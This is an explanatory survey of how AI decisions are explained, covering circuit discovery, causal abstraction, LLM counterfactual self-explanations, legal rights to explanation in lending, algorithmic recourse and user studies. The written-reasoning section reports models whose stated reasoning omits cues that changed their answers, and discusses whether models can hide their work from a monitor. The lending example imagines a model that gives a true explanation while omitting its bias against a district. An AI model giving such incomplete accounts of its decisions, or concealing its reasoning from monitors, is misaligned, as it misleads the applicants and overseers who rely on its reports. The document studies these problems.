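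To explain a behaviour that appears across many sentences, such as choosing "Mary" over "John", researchers often look for a circuit, the set of components responsible for it. But a circuit found with some sentences may fail on others. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) searched GPT-2, an early language model, for circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects. On one sentence about teachers and a parent, the circuit found with that sentence shifted the model's preference by 0.07 in the intended direction, while the circuit found with a sentence about senators shifted it by 0.22 in the wrong direction.

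One possible reason is that the model uses different mechanisms for different sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that the standard methods merge such mechanisms into one circuit when the examples are mixed, and proposes sorting the examples into groups first. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds instead that circuits with different components can carry out the same computation. Both findings may be right, since the papers used different mixtures of examples. A list of components is not enough to show whether two circuits work differently.

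*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate that depends on the sampled prompts and search settings as well as the model. Researchers seldom report how uncertain these estimates are, so their causal explanations usually lack an epistemic one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a demanding standard for a circuit: patching it should restore the behaviour, disabling it should remove the behaviour, a simpler replacement should preserve the behaviour, and the effects should carry over to new examples.

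### Causal abstraction

A circuit shows where a computation happens. To say what the computation is, researchers propose a short algorithm and test whether the network carries it out. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, provide the theory for this. An algorithm is a faithful simplification of the network's own equations if interventions on it have the same results as the matching interventions on the network. In symbols,

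$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, $i$ is an intervention on the network, $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network and then translating the result should give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it.

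Suppose a network has learned the lending table, and we think that one group of neurons records whether the applicant has both a job and a deposit. We can't check this from the table's inputs and outputs alone, so we run the network on row 2, where the applicant has both, and save the activity of these neurons. Then we copy it into a run on row 7, where the applicant has only a guarantor. If we are right, the network should now approve the applicant. If the neurons record only the deposit, the network should treat the case as row 5 (a deposit and a guarantor) and refer it.

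Researchers call such a copy an interchange intervention, a term Geiger and colleagues treat as a synonym for activation patching. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of copies after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network at 100% accuracy and only an approximate one below that.

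### A test that an untrained network can pass

Networks often spread one piece of information over many neurons, so researchers use a program to search for the right translation. They usually allow only linear translations, which amount to rotating the activations before reading them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, under fairly weak assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task.

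Their experiments went further than the proof. They tested whether language models matched an algorithm that first records the order in which the names appear in sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a flexible enough translation between model and algorithm, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even on models with random numbers in place of trained ones. These models had learned nothing, so the match must have come from the translation, which was itself a trained neural network. Two small trained models that couldn't do the task could also be matched to the algorithm.

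Linear translations were more discriminating, and came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained. But researchers who allow only linear translations assume that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. Researchers therefore risk missing a real mechanism if they require linear translations, and finding one that doesn't exist if they allow more flexible ones.

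Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the proof but keep the theory. In their view, a network that matches an algorithm under some strange translation does implement it, since we can use the translation to control the network. But such a claim can be true without explaining much. A good explanation should also let us predict what the network will do with new inputs. If a child uses a general rule about sameness to judge correctly whether two shapes or two faces match, the child should also be able to judge whether two arrows match. A translation fitted to the old examples gives us no reason to expect it to hold for new ones.

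This reply is sensible, but it means researchers have to show more than high accuracy on the prompts used in the search, which is weak evidence by itself. Success on new kinds of prompt is much better evidence. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear translations helped predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task.

### What an experiment allows one to say

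Researchers sometimes describe their results more strongly than the experiments justify. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims by Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual. Their main example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests:

| Finding | What one may say | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
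| Activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses | One can read off refusal from this layer | Whether the model uses this information |
| Changing the activations changes how often it refuses | Intervening here affects refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new prompts |
| On one prompt, a changed activation would have turned compliance into refusal | This change would have caused refusal in this run | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

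Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. In a typical case, researchers describe a patching result as "the circuit" for a behaviour, when other circuits might also produce it. The study graded the wording of the claims by their verbs, so it doesn't follow that half the findings are wrong.

They also place activation patching on the second rung, and so deny that it provides counterfactual evidence. This is right for the averages that researchers usually report. If patches restore 75% of a difference on average, they may restore 75% of it on every prompt, or all of it on 75% of prompts and none on the rest. We can't infer from the average what would have happened on a particular prompt.

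For a single prompt, the objection is weaker. A network with no random elements computes the same activations every time it runs on the same prompt, so researchers can rerun the case in question with one activation changed. In the Colosseum example, the score would have been +2 with that change. If the model then picks its word at random, the rerun establishes the word's probability, but not which word would have been chosen. A counterfactual about meaning, such as "if the model had taken the building for the Colosseum, it would have preferred Rome", is harder to establish because researchers must also show that the activation they copied carries the building's identity and nothing else that affects the score.

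### Four claims in one paragraph

An applicant can't patch a lender's model but may be able to ask it for an explanation. Suppose the lender uses a language model instead of the three-question tool, and it writes: "I refused this application because there is no deposit. I did not refer it, because that needs a guarantor. With a deposit I would have approved it. I am 90% sure that this is the right decision." This answer contains all four kinds of explanation, and each needs its own test.

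| Claim | Kind | Test |
|---|---|---|
| There was no deposit | causal | Vary the deposit and everything else in the file, and see what affects the decision |
| A referral needs a guarantor | contrastive | Add a guarantor and see whether the model refers the case |
| A deposit would have led to approval | counterfactual | Submit the file with a deposit in a new conversation |
| The decision is 90% certain | epistemic | Collect many decisions with this stated confidence and count how many were right |

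A model can pass one test and fail another. Suppose it also marks down applicants from a certain district, so that this applicant would have been approved with either a deposit or a different address. The model's statement "With a deposit I would have approved it" is then true, but it leaves out the effect of the address, which the applicant would want to know about.

Researchers can use experiments on a model's internals to check what it writes about itself, or to train it to describe itself more accurately. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) patched many layers and positions, recorded whether each patch changed the answer, and built training data from the results. Most tests of models' own accounts, however, only compare what a model writes with what it later does.

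### Asking for the smallest change

The counterfactual claim is the easiest to check, because one can make the change and ask the model again. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* with three simple prediction tasks. One was to predict from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The other two, on house prices and heart disease, used four features each. Every feature had a limited number of values, so the researchers could ask each model about every possible combination, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, and find exactly where its answer changed.

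They then asked the model to alter each case so that it would have given the other answer, and submitted the altered case in a new conversation. An explanation was valid if the answer did change. To see whether it was also minimal, they measured how much further the model had moved than it needed to:

$$\text{excess distance} = d(z, z') - d(z, z_M),$$

where $z$ is the original case, $z'$ the model's altered version and $z_M$ the nearest case with the other answer. The distance $d$ averages the changes in all the features, each as a fraction of that feature's range, so 1 is the distance from one extreme of the data to the other.

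When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave a valid one. The counterfactuals from OpenAI's o3 were valid every time on all three tasks, but their average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 often described the largest house the data allowed, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Such an answer is valid but would tell a homeowner almost nothing about which features matter to o3's predictions.

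When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often made changes that were too small. On the income task, average validity across the models fell from 97% to 36%. The valid answers were close to minimal, with an average excess distance of 0.01 or 0.02 for o3. The table shows how often each model found exactly the smallest change when asked for it.

| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
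|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 32% | 10% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 7% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 4% | 12% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 4% | 13% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21% | 10% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | 11% | 10% |
| o3 | 26% | 24% | 18% |

Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple reasons for the invalid explanations. The models' answers were consistent enough to predict, since 91% of Llama's invalid explanations remained invalid under all 50 rewordings of the income question. Arithmetic was not always the obstacle either, because o3 picked the closest of four cases every time in a separate test.

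A more likely cause is that the models did not try to predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 samples of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering, and found that it compared distances correctly but treated the decision as that of another model it could not inspect. Telling it to predict its own answers step by step raised validity only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues point out that training rewards models for knowledge of the world, not for predicting what they would do in another conversation.

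These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better. The tasks were also much simpler than real decisions. A model has far more ways to miss the smallest change when a file has 40 features.

### Do larger models explain themselves better?

Mayne and colleagues saw no clear connection between a model's general ability and its success, but Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that success was strongly connected with model size. They tested ten models from two families, Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5 to 72 billion). Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible so that the label would change, and then classified the edited version. In one task the texts were film reviews, and a model might change "dull, predictable" to "engaging, enjoyable". In the other,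 the model judged whether one sentence follows from another.

The flip rate is the share of edits that changed the model's own label. Kalyvas and colleagues estimate that it rises by about 12 percentage points each time model size doubles. The table gives averages over three wordings of the request.

| Task | Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama | 4% | 89% |
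| Film reviews | Qwen | 12% | 87% |
| Sentence pairs | Llama | 20% | 88% |
| Sentence pairs | Qwen | 51% | 94% |

The trend stopped in the largest Qwen models. From 32 to 72 billion parameters, the average flip rate fell from 89% to 87% on film reviews and stayed at 94% on sentence pairs. The study appeared in 2026, but both model families date from 2024, so it doesn't show how the newest models perform.

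The flip rates of the large models look much better than Mayne and colleagues' figures for minimal changes, but the tasks differ. Swapping "dull" for "engaging" changes a review's meaning a lot while keeping most of its words. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text survived, and they don't claim that the edits were the smallest possible. When the input is a house described by numbers, making sure of a flip requires a large change in those numbers, so the measured distance exceeds the minimum.

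The flip rate may also reflect general competence. A model can turn a bad review into a good one without self-knowledge, and if it classifies reviews sensibly, any sensible edit will flip its label. Larger models are better at both editing and classifying. Testing whether a model's edits flip its own labels more often than they flip the labels of an equally capable model could separate self-knowledge from competence, but Kalyvas and colleagues did not do this.

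### Asking for the reason first

In one of the three requests, Kalyvas and colleagues asked the model to list the words responsible for its label and then change only those words. They compared the edits with words that people had marked as evidence. Listing the words first gave the closest match to people's choices in 15 of 20 tests and preserved the most text, also in 15 of 20. They conclude that such explanations look more human but are less faithful to the model.

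The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second depends on which prompt is used for comparison. The flip rate averaged 63% when the model gave its reason first, 62% with the plain request and 65% when the original classification stayed in the conversation. Asking for the reason first beat the plain request in 11 of the 20 tests, but it produced less faithful explanations in all six tests of Qwen models with 14 billion parameters or more, in one case by 11 points. It therefore made explanations more human-like but not reliably more faithful.

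A reader who judges an explanation by how reasonable it sounds could therefore be misled, because the words that would have persuaded a person are not always the ones that determined the model's answer.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this reasoning can help cause the answer, because the model generates each new word from all the earlier ones. Researchers test whether it does by changing or cutting the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. If the model gives the same answer without the reasoning, the reasoning was not a but-for cause.

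Researchers also test whether a model's reasoning omits causes of its answer. They add a cue to the prompt, such as a hint that a certain answer is correct. If the cue changes the answer but doesn't appear in the reasoning, the reasoning is an incomplete account of what determined the answer. Turpin and colleagues found such omissions in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), and Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found them again in models trained to reason at length.

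Mayne and colleagues describe the faithfulness of such reasoning as disputed, but add that the reasoning has contained enough information about decisions to be useful in practice. In their own study, for example, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning revealed that it was thinking about some other model's decision. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue that when a task is hard enough that a model needs to write out its steps to succeed, the model struggles to hide what it is doing from a monitor. On an easy task, the model can reach the answer without the text, so the text is weaker evidence of how it got there.

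In the lending example, a model hardly needs to reason in writing to notice that a deposit is missing. An auditor who suspects that the model uses the applicant's address should therefore change the address and run the model again, whether or not the written reasoning mentions it.

### Confidence stated in words

Researchers can test the calibration of "I am 90% sure" the same way they test any other probability. For vaguer phrases such as "fairly confident", someone must first decide what probability they express.

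A different test is whether the words match the model's own uncertainty. "Almost certain" describes a model's behaviour well if it gives the same answer 95 times out of 100, but not if it changes its answer half the time. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested for this agreement in *MetaFaith* and found that models mostly failed to achieve it.

A model can pass this test and still be badly calibrated. Llama's predictions about income were stable across 50 wordings, except for people close to the point where its answer changed. "I am sure" would therefore have accurately described how stable most of its answers were. But a model can give the same wrong answer under every wording, and detecting that requires data about the people's actual incomes.

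Confidence in the decision is also separate from confidence in the explanation. When the seven models in Mayne and colleagues' study proposed the smallest change that would alter their income predictions, they were right 36% of the time on average. A statement such as "if you had one more year of education, I would have predicted a higher income" sounds certain, but a calibrated confidence for it would have been about 36%.

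## Notices of refusal: reasons, required changes and recourse

Suppose the lender writes to the applicant in row 4, "We refused your application because you had no deposit." The applicant could read this as the cause of the refusal, as the reason the tool refused rather than approved them, or as advice to find a deposit and apply again. The statement is incomplete as a cause, because the missing guarantor mattered too, but it correctly answers "Why refusal rather than approval?" Whether it is good advice depends on where the deposit comes from, what else changes while the applicant is saving, and whether the lender still uses the same model by then.

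European and American law both require lenders to explain some refusals, but neither clearly separates these three readings.

### The European right to an explanation

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed that anything further was a trade secret. But the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

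In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what explanation a refused customer can demand under the GDPR. The right covers decisions made by a computer without human involvement that have legal or similarly serious effects. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. It can't simply send a formula or describe every step of the calculation, because most people couldn't follow either. It also can't refuse to explain because its system is too complex. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used.

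The Court also said that, in a case of credit profiling like CK's, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed in 2017. But the Court left the decision to the Austrian judges, and did not make counterfactuals compulsory or rule that they are always enough.

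A counterfactual alone may not meet the Court's other requirements. "With a deposit, the tool would have approved you" is true of row 4, but it doesn't tell the applicant that the tool also used their answer about a job. According to the Court, the right's main purpose is to let people put their side and contest the decision. Someone who wants to contest a refusal needs to know what counted against them, even if changing it would not have been the easiest way to get the loan. CK also needed to know why the score she received differed from the one that led to her being refused the contract, and the Court held that the agency must explain any such difference.

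The right still applies when a company claims that the information is a trade secret. The company must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court held that Austria could not keep a law that, as a general rule, excluded access to such information.

Some lawyers and computer scientists think the GDPR requires a further kind of explanation. *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani, 2021) argues that a company must also justify its decision by showing that the rules permitted it. A true causal explanation may instead show that the decision broke the rules. For example, a lender that admits it refused someone because of their religion has explained the refusal, but has also given the applicant grounds for a lawsuit.

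The ruling requires Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it arrived at CK's score. It does not require an epistemic explanation, which would include how often people with that score fail to pay and how many past customers the estimate is based on.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right may not help an applicant whose case goes to a loan officer, like the one in row 3, because a person makes the final decision. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so it can apply even when a person decides. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only to decisions with serious effects, and only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk,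 as the trade federation Leaseurope notes.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether any applicant can use it yet. Shortly before that date, the EU adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The text on EUR-Lex postpones the main rules on high-risk systems of this type to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that these include the rules on which systems are high-risk. The amendments did not postpone Article 86, so the right now depends on a classification that has not taken effect.

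Another amended provision makes the problem worse. If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed rules apply, the Act binds the organisations that use it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same. Read literally, this would exempt every private lender that uses an existing credit model, perhaps for years. A court might instead hold that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, and that the right has existed since August. Until a court rules, a refused applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR, provided the decision was fully automated.

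### Principal reasons in American credit law

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders that refuse credit to send an "adverse action notice" with the specific reasons, in practice no more than four. The lender must give the actual reasons and include every principal factor. A sample form lists reasons such as "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

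Neither the statutes nor the regulation clearly defines a principal reason, as Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that a lender could look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below either the average for applicants who only just passed or the average for all applicants.

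Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and approves anyone with at least 100. An applicant has 95.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 20 | 45 | 22 |
| Years in the same job | 35 | 30 | 40 |
| Savings | 40 | 25 | 28 |
| Total | 95 | 100 | 90 |

The first method gives credit history as the principal reason, because it is 25 points below the average. The second gives time in the job, which is 5 points below. The principal reason therefore depends on the baseline the lender chooses, as Shapley values do. Barocas and colleagues add that it is unclear whether lenders use either method.

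Now suppose that another year in the same job would add 5 points. The nearest counterfactual is then "With one more year in your job, we would have approved you." An applicant who hears only this won't learn how weak their credit history is, and one who hears only about their credit history won't learn how close they came to approval. According to Barocas and colleagues, principal reasons are meant to justify a decision by naming what counted against the applicant, while counterfactuals are meant to help the applicant get a different decision next time.

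Principal reasons are also vaguer. The commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. An applicant who reads this may not know whether a longer or shorter residence would help, let alone how long it would need to be.

The federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), published two circulars on how these rules apply to complicated models. The later one, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), stated that lenders using AI may not pick reasons from the sample form if those reasons do not accurately and specifically identify why they refused the applicant. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The regulation still requires lenders to give the actual reasons, with no exception for AI, but lenders and courts no longer have the regulator's official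 view of what that requirement means when a model uses hundreds of features.

### What the reasons take for granted

Barocas and colleagues argue that principal reasons and counterfactuals are useful to applicants only under assumptions that lenders rarely examine. One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. "Earn $5,000 more" could mean finding a new job, asking for a raise or working longer hours, which take different amounts of time. If the applicant would also qualify after another six months in their current job, it makes no sense to spend those six months working for a raise. But someone who needs the money now and can change jobs tomorrow may prefer to change jobs.

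The explanations also assume that everything else stays the same. An applicant who follows the advice to earn more by taking a better-paid job resets their length of employment to zero, and may be refused again. Waiting for a raise in the current job increases both income and length of employment, so the applicant may need a smaller raise than the lender stated.

Searches for the nearest input often divide each feature by its usual spread, which also assumes that the training data can show how to compare changes in different features. This scaling helped in the example of the law students. But incomes can vary widely among applicants even when an individual applicant, such as a nurse on a fixed pay scale, can't easily earn more.

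Lenders also give advice without considering the rest of a person's life. Suppose the applicant in row 4 sells their car to raise the deposit, then loses their job because they can no longer get to work. Their application now matches row 6, and the tool rejects it again.

The remaining assumptions concern the model. It has to be stable over time and monotonic, meaning that if some increase in a feature helps, a larger one does not hurt. Without monotonicity, a lender could truthfully tell an applicant "with £5,000 more, we would have approved you" and still refuse them if they earned £8,000 more. The decision also has to be a simple yes or no, because a lender that offers different interest rates has no single boundary for the applicant to cross.

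Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in asking lenders to tailor their advice to each applicant. The explanations are supposed to respect people's autonomy, yet a lender that selects the most suitable change is deciding what is best for the applicant. To do that well, it would need to intrude on the applicant's privacy by learning about their family, health and plans.

A lender can also use its choice of reasons for its own benefit. If either a deposit or a guarantor would prevent a refusal, a lender that earns commission on guarantor insurance has a motive to mention only the guarantor. The letter would be true, and the applicant could not detect the omission.

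Listing several changes is the obvious remedy, but it gradually reveals the model. Suppose the lender told the applicants in rows 4, 6 and 8 the smallest change that would lead to approval and the smallest that would lead to referral. Together, the three letters would reveal seven of the table's eight rows. There is far more to reveal in a real model, but a company that regards its model as a trade secret will still want to limit how many changes it lists.

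### From a changed input to an action

Recourse is an action a person can take in the world to obtain a better decision. A counterfactual describes a file that the lender would have approved, but not how to get there. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show the difference with the loan example that Beckers also uses, in which salary plus five times savings must reach 225,000 and people save 30% of their salary. The applicant, with a salary of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, is 25,000 short. To work out the raise they need, write

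$$\text{savings} = 0.3 \times \text{salary} + U,$$

where $U$ stands for everything else that affects this person's savings. We can work out $U$ from what we know about the applicant: 30% of 75,000 is 22,500, and they have 25,000, so $U$ is 2,500. Keeping that amount fixed and letting the salary rise to $s$, we need

$$s + 5\,(0.3s + 2{,}500) \geq 225{,}000,$$

which holds once $s$ reaches 85,000.

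| Change | Salary | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| Savings only | 75,000 | 30,000 | 225,000 |
| Salary only, with savings held fixed | 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 |
| Salary, with its effect on savings | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 |

The applicant needs a raise of only 10,000 rather than 25,000. To match the third line exactly, they would have to receive the larger raise and then get rid of the extra 7,500 they would normally have saved from it. Someone who took "a salary of 100,000" as advice might give up on a loan they could have got with the smaller raise.

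Karimi and colleagues therefore propose searching for the cheapest action instead of the nearest input:

$$A^* \in \arg\min_{A}\; \mathrm{cost}(A; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_A) \neq h(x).$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's file, $h$ is the lender's rule and $A$ is a set of interventions, such as raising the salary to 85,000. $x_A$ is the file after the interventions and all their effects on the applicant's other features. The difficulty of an intervention depends on the person, since one applicant may find it easier to save 5,000 and another to earn 10,000 more.

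They also prove that a person who follows ordinary counterfactual advice, making only the listed changes, will in general end up with the file the lender described if and only if the features they change do not affect any others. In the example, "save 5,000 more" meets this condition because savings do not affect salary. "Earn 25,000 more" does not, because salary affects savings. That advice would still work, but the raise would be more than twice as large as necessary.

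Advice can fail if it ignores how changing one factor affects others. Karimi and colleagues imagine rice farmers who receive a model-based recommendation to plant on higher ground for a better harvest. Moving the paddy uphill also lowers its temperature, so the predicted harvest may not change. Advice to take a new job can fail in the same way, because the move resets the applicant's length of employment.

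The method needs an accurate causal model of people's lives, and lenders seldom have one. If our applicant saves only 10% of any raise, a salary of 85,000 brings their savings to 26,000 and their total to 215,000, so the lender refuses them again. They would have needed a salary of about 91,700. The 30% figure might be right on average and still wrong for many of the people who rely on it. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes follow-up work that proved nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. With only a graph of which features affect which, a program can look for actions that are very likely to work.

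Wachter and colleagues, whose search ignores effects between features, had suggested the more modest remedy of calculating changes in income and career together, so that the result describes a realistic person. This avoids some impossible advice, but somebody still has to decide which changes go together.

### Approval without a better chance of repayment

An action that is certain to win approval may not improve the applicant's ability to repay, as with the deposit borrowed from a brother. A search for the easiest action that changes the decision could well recommend borrowing it. Barocas and colleagues treat this kind of gaming as another result of the gap between features and actions. The lender expects the applicant to save for a deposit, but the reason "you had no deposit" doesn't rule out getting one in other ways.

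König and colleagues, who distinguish acceptance from improvement in their example of the cough drops, propose a different target. Their improvement-focused recourse looks for the cheapest action $a$ that makes the good outcome likely enough:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid x, \mathrm{do}(a)) \geq \gamma.$$

In the lending case, $Y = 1$ means that the applicant repays, and $\gamma$ is a chosen level of confidence, such as 90%. The condition is about repayment, whereas Karimi and colleagues' condition is about the lender's decision. Paying off another debt might satisfy this repayment condition, but borrowing the deposit would not.

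Improvement does not automatically lead to approval. An applicant who recovers from a serious illness may be much more likely to repay, but health is not one of the tool's inputs, so they remain in row 4. König and colleagues therefore also redesign the decision system to predict accurately both before and after people act on its recommendations, so that those who improve are approved. They show that this works if the causal knowledge behind it is correct. Their method requires more causal knowledge than Karimi and colleagues' does, because the lender must know what causes people to repay, not only how their features affect one another.

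Recommending improvement serves lenders, and also applicants who would otherwise take on a debt they can't afford. But an applicant may have good reasons to want the loan now and be confident of repaying it, whatever the records suggest. A lender that doesn't mention the deposit because some people would borrow it is making the paternalistic choice that Barocas and colleagues warn about, and is withholding one of the actual reasons for the refusal. A better letter would give that reason and then explain in a separate sentence what tends to make repayment more likely, because people readily mistake the reason for a refusal for advice on how to become more likely to repay.

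### Advice that expires

Saving for a deposit can take years, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. Barocas and colleagues list a stable model among the hidden assumptions, and Karimi and colleagues also assume a fixed one. An applicant who makes every change recommended in the letter can then find that the new model has different requirements.

Advice to refused applicants can itself change the data so that the advice stops working. Suppose that 100 careful savers have deposits and 10 of them default, while 30 out of 100 people without deposits default. The lender approves groups with a default rate below 15%, so it approves people with deposits and advises the others to get one. If all 100 of the others borrow a deposit, they become eligible for loans, but 30 of them still default. Now 40 of the 200 people with deposits default, or 20%. After retraining its model on this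 data, the lender refuses everyone with a deposit, and the careful savers lose access to loans although nothing about them has changed.

If the 100 people had instead done something that cut their own default rate to 10%, the rate among people with deposits would have stayed at 10%, and the lender could have kept approving them. Advice that leads to real improvement is therefore less likely to stop working because people follow it. It can still stop working for other reasons, such as a recession or the lender deciding to take fewer risks.

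A lender could deal with this by putting a deadline on its advice and promising to apply its current rule until then: "If you have saved this deposit by next December, and your other details have not changed, we will approve you." The applicant could plan around this promise. The lender would have to approve some people whom its newer model would refuse, so it would have a reason to check beforehand that the recommended change makes people more likely to repay.

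## How people understand the different kinds

"The tool refused you because you had no deposit" and "With a deposit, the tool would have approved you" both come from comparing rows 4 and 2 of the lending table, but people in experiments respond to them differently, mostly in how much they like them. Designers of explanation software have seldom tested how users respond. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which only 21% included any test with users. About 7% tested the particular properties their method was supposed to have.

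### One possibility or two

The psychologist Ruth Byrne holds that people understand a statement by imagining the situations it describes. "Because you had no deposit" brings to mind one situation, in which there is no deposit and the tool refuses. "If only you had had a deposit" brings to mind two, the imagined approval and the actual refusal. According to this dual-possibility theory, a counterfactual gives people more possibilities to reason about but takes more effort to understand.

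Eye-tracking gives the theory some support. Warren and colleagues report that people who hear a causal statement look at a single picture on a screen, while people who hear a counterfactual look at more than one. People also come up with twice as many causal explanations as counterfactuals when asked to reflect on an imagined bad event.

People can also answer the two questions with different factors. In three studies with written scenarios, Mandel and Lehman (1996), *Counterfactual Thinking and Ascriptions of Cause and Preventability*, found that people asked for causes mostly named things that tend to occur with such outcomes, while people asked how events might have gone differently mostly named things that somebody could have controlled. After a crash, for example, someone may say that a drunk driver caused it, yet think "if only I had taken the other road home". A refused applicant might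 similarly blame a lack of savings, but think "if only I had asked my aunt to be my guarantor".

Thinking in counterfactuals does not necessarily change what people believe about causes. In *Effect of Counterfactual and Factual Thinking on Causal Judgments* (Mandel, 2003), 192 students recalled a conflict with someone they knew. Half thought about what one of the people involved could have done differently, and half about what that person had done that led to the outcome. They then rated how far the person had caused the conflict, could have prevented it, was to blame for it and had control over it. Overall, the two groups' ratings did not reliably differ, and two further experiments had the same result. For conflicts from the past month, however, thinking about what the person had done led people to hold that person more responsible.

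Mandel argues that counterfactual and causal statements often express much the same thought. "If only I hadn't left work late, I would have avoided the accident" means roughly that leaving late led to the accident. However, his participants supplied their own thoughts about their own lives, whereas the user of an AI system reads a sentence about a model they know little about.

### "Because" and "if" in a drink-driving app

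Warren and colleagues tested counterfactual and causal explanations on 127 people with a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five features: units drunk, body weight, drinking time, gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty. Participants guessed its output for 40 people and saw the right answer after each guess. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. A second group read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and a third read only that he was over the limit. All three groups then predicted the output for 40 new people without feedback.

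The table gives the average share of correct predictions over both phases, and the ratings of satisfaction and trust, each out of 40.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People predicted more accurately with counterfactuals than with the outcome alone, but only by about two answers in 40. The causal group's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of either other group. Ratings differed more than accuracy did, as people liked and trusted counterfactuals much more than causal explanations, which they rated no better than no explanation.

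Participants could already see that John drank 4 units, so they learned from the causal sentence only which feature to look at. Those who read the counterfactual also learned that 3 units would have put him under the limit. The two groups therefore received different amounts of information as well as different wording, and the low ratings may have little to do with the word "because".

People got better between the two phases at judging cases by gender or by a full or empty stomach, but not by units, weight or time. They improved whichever explanation they read, so the improvement probably came from practice. Warren and colleagues suggest that people might likewise find it easier to follow advice to move a credit score from "bad" to "good" than from 3.4 to 4.6, though they did not test this.

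### The same content in both forms

In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) matched the content of the two kinds of explanation more closely. One group read that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units, and the other that she was under the limit because she drank few units. Neither explanation included the number of units that would have made the difference. Celar and Byrne ran four experiments and report 731 participants in total, but the groups they list add up to 720.

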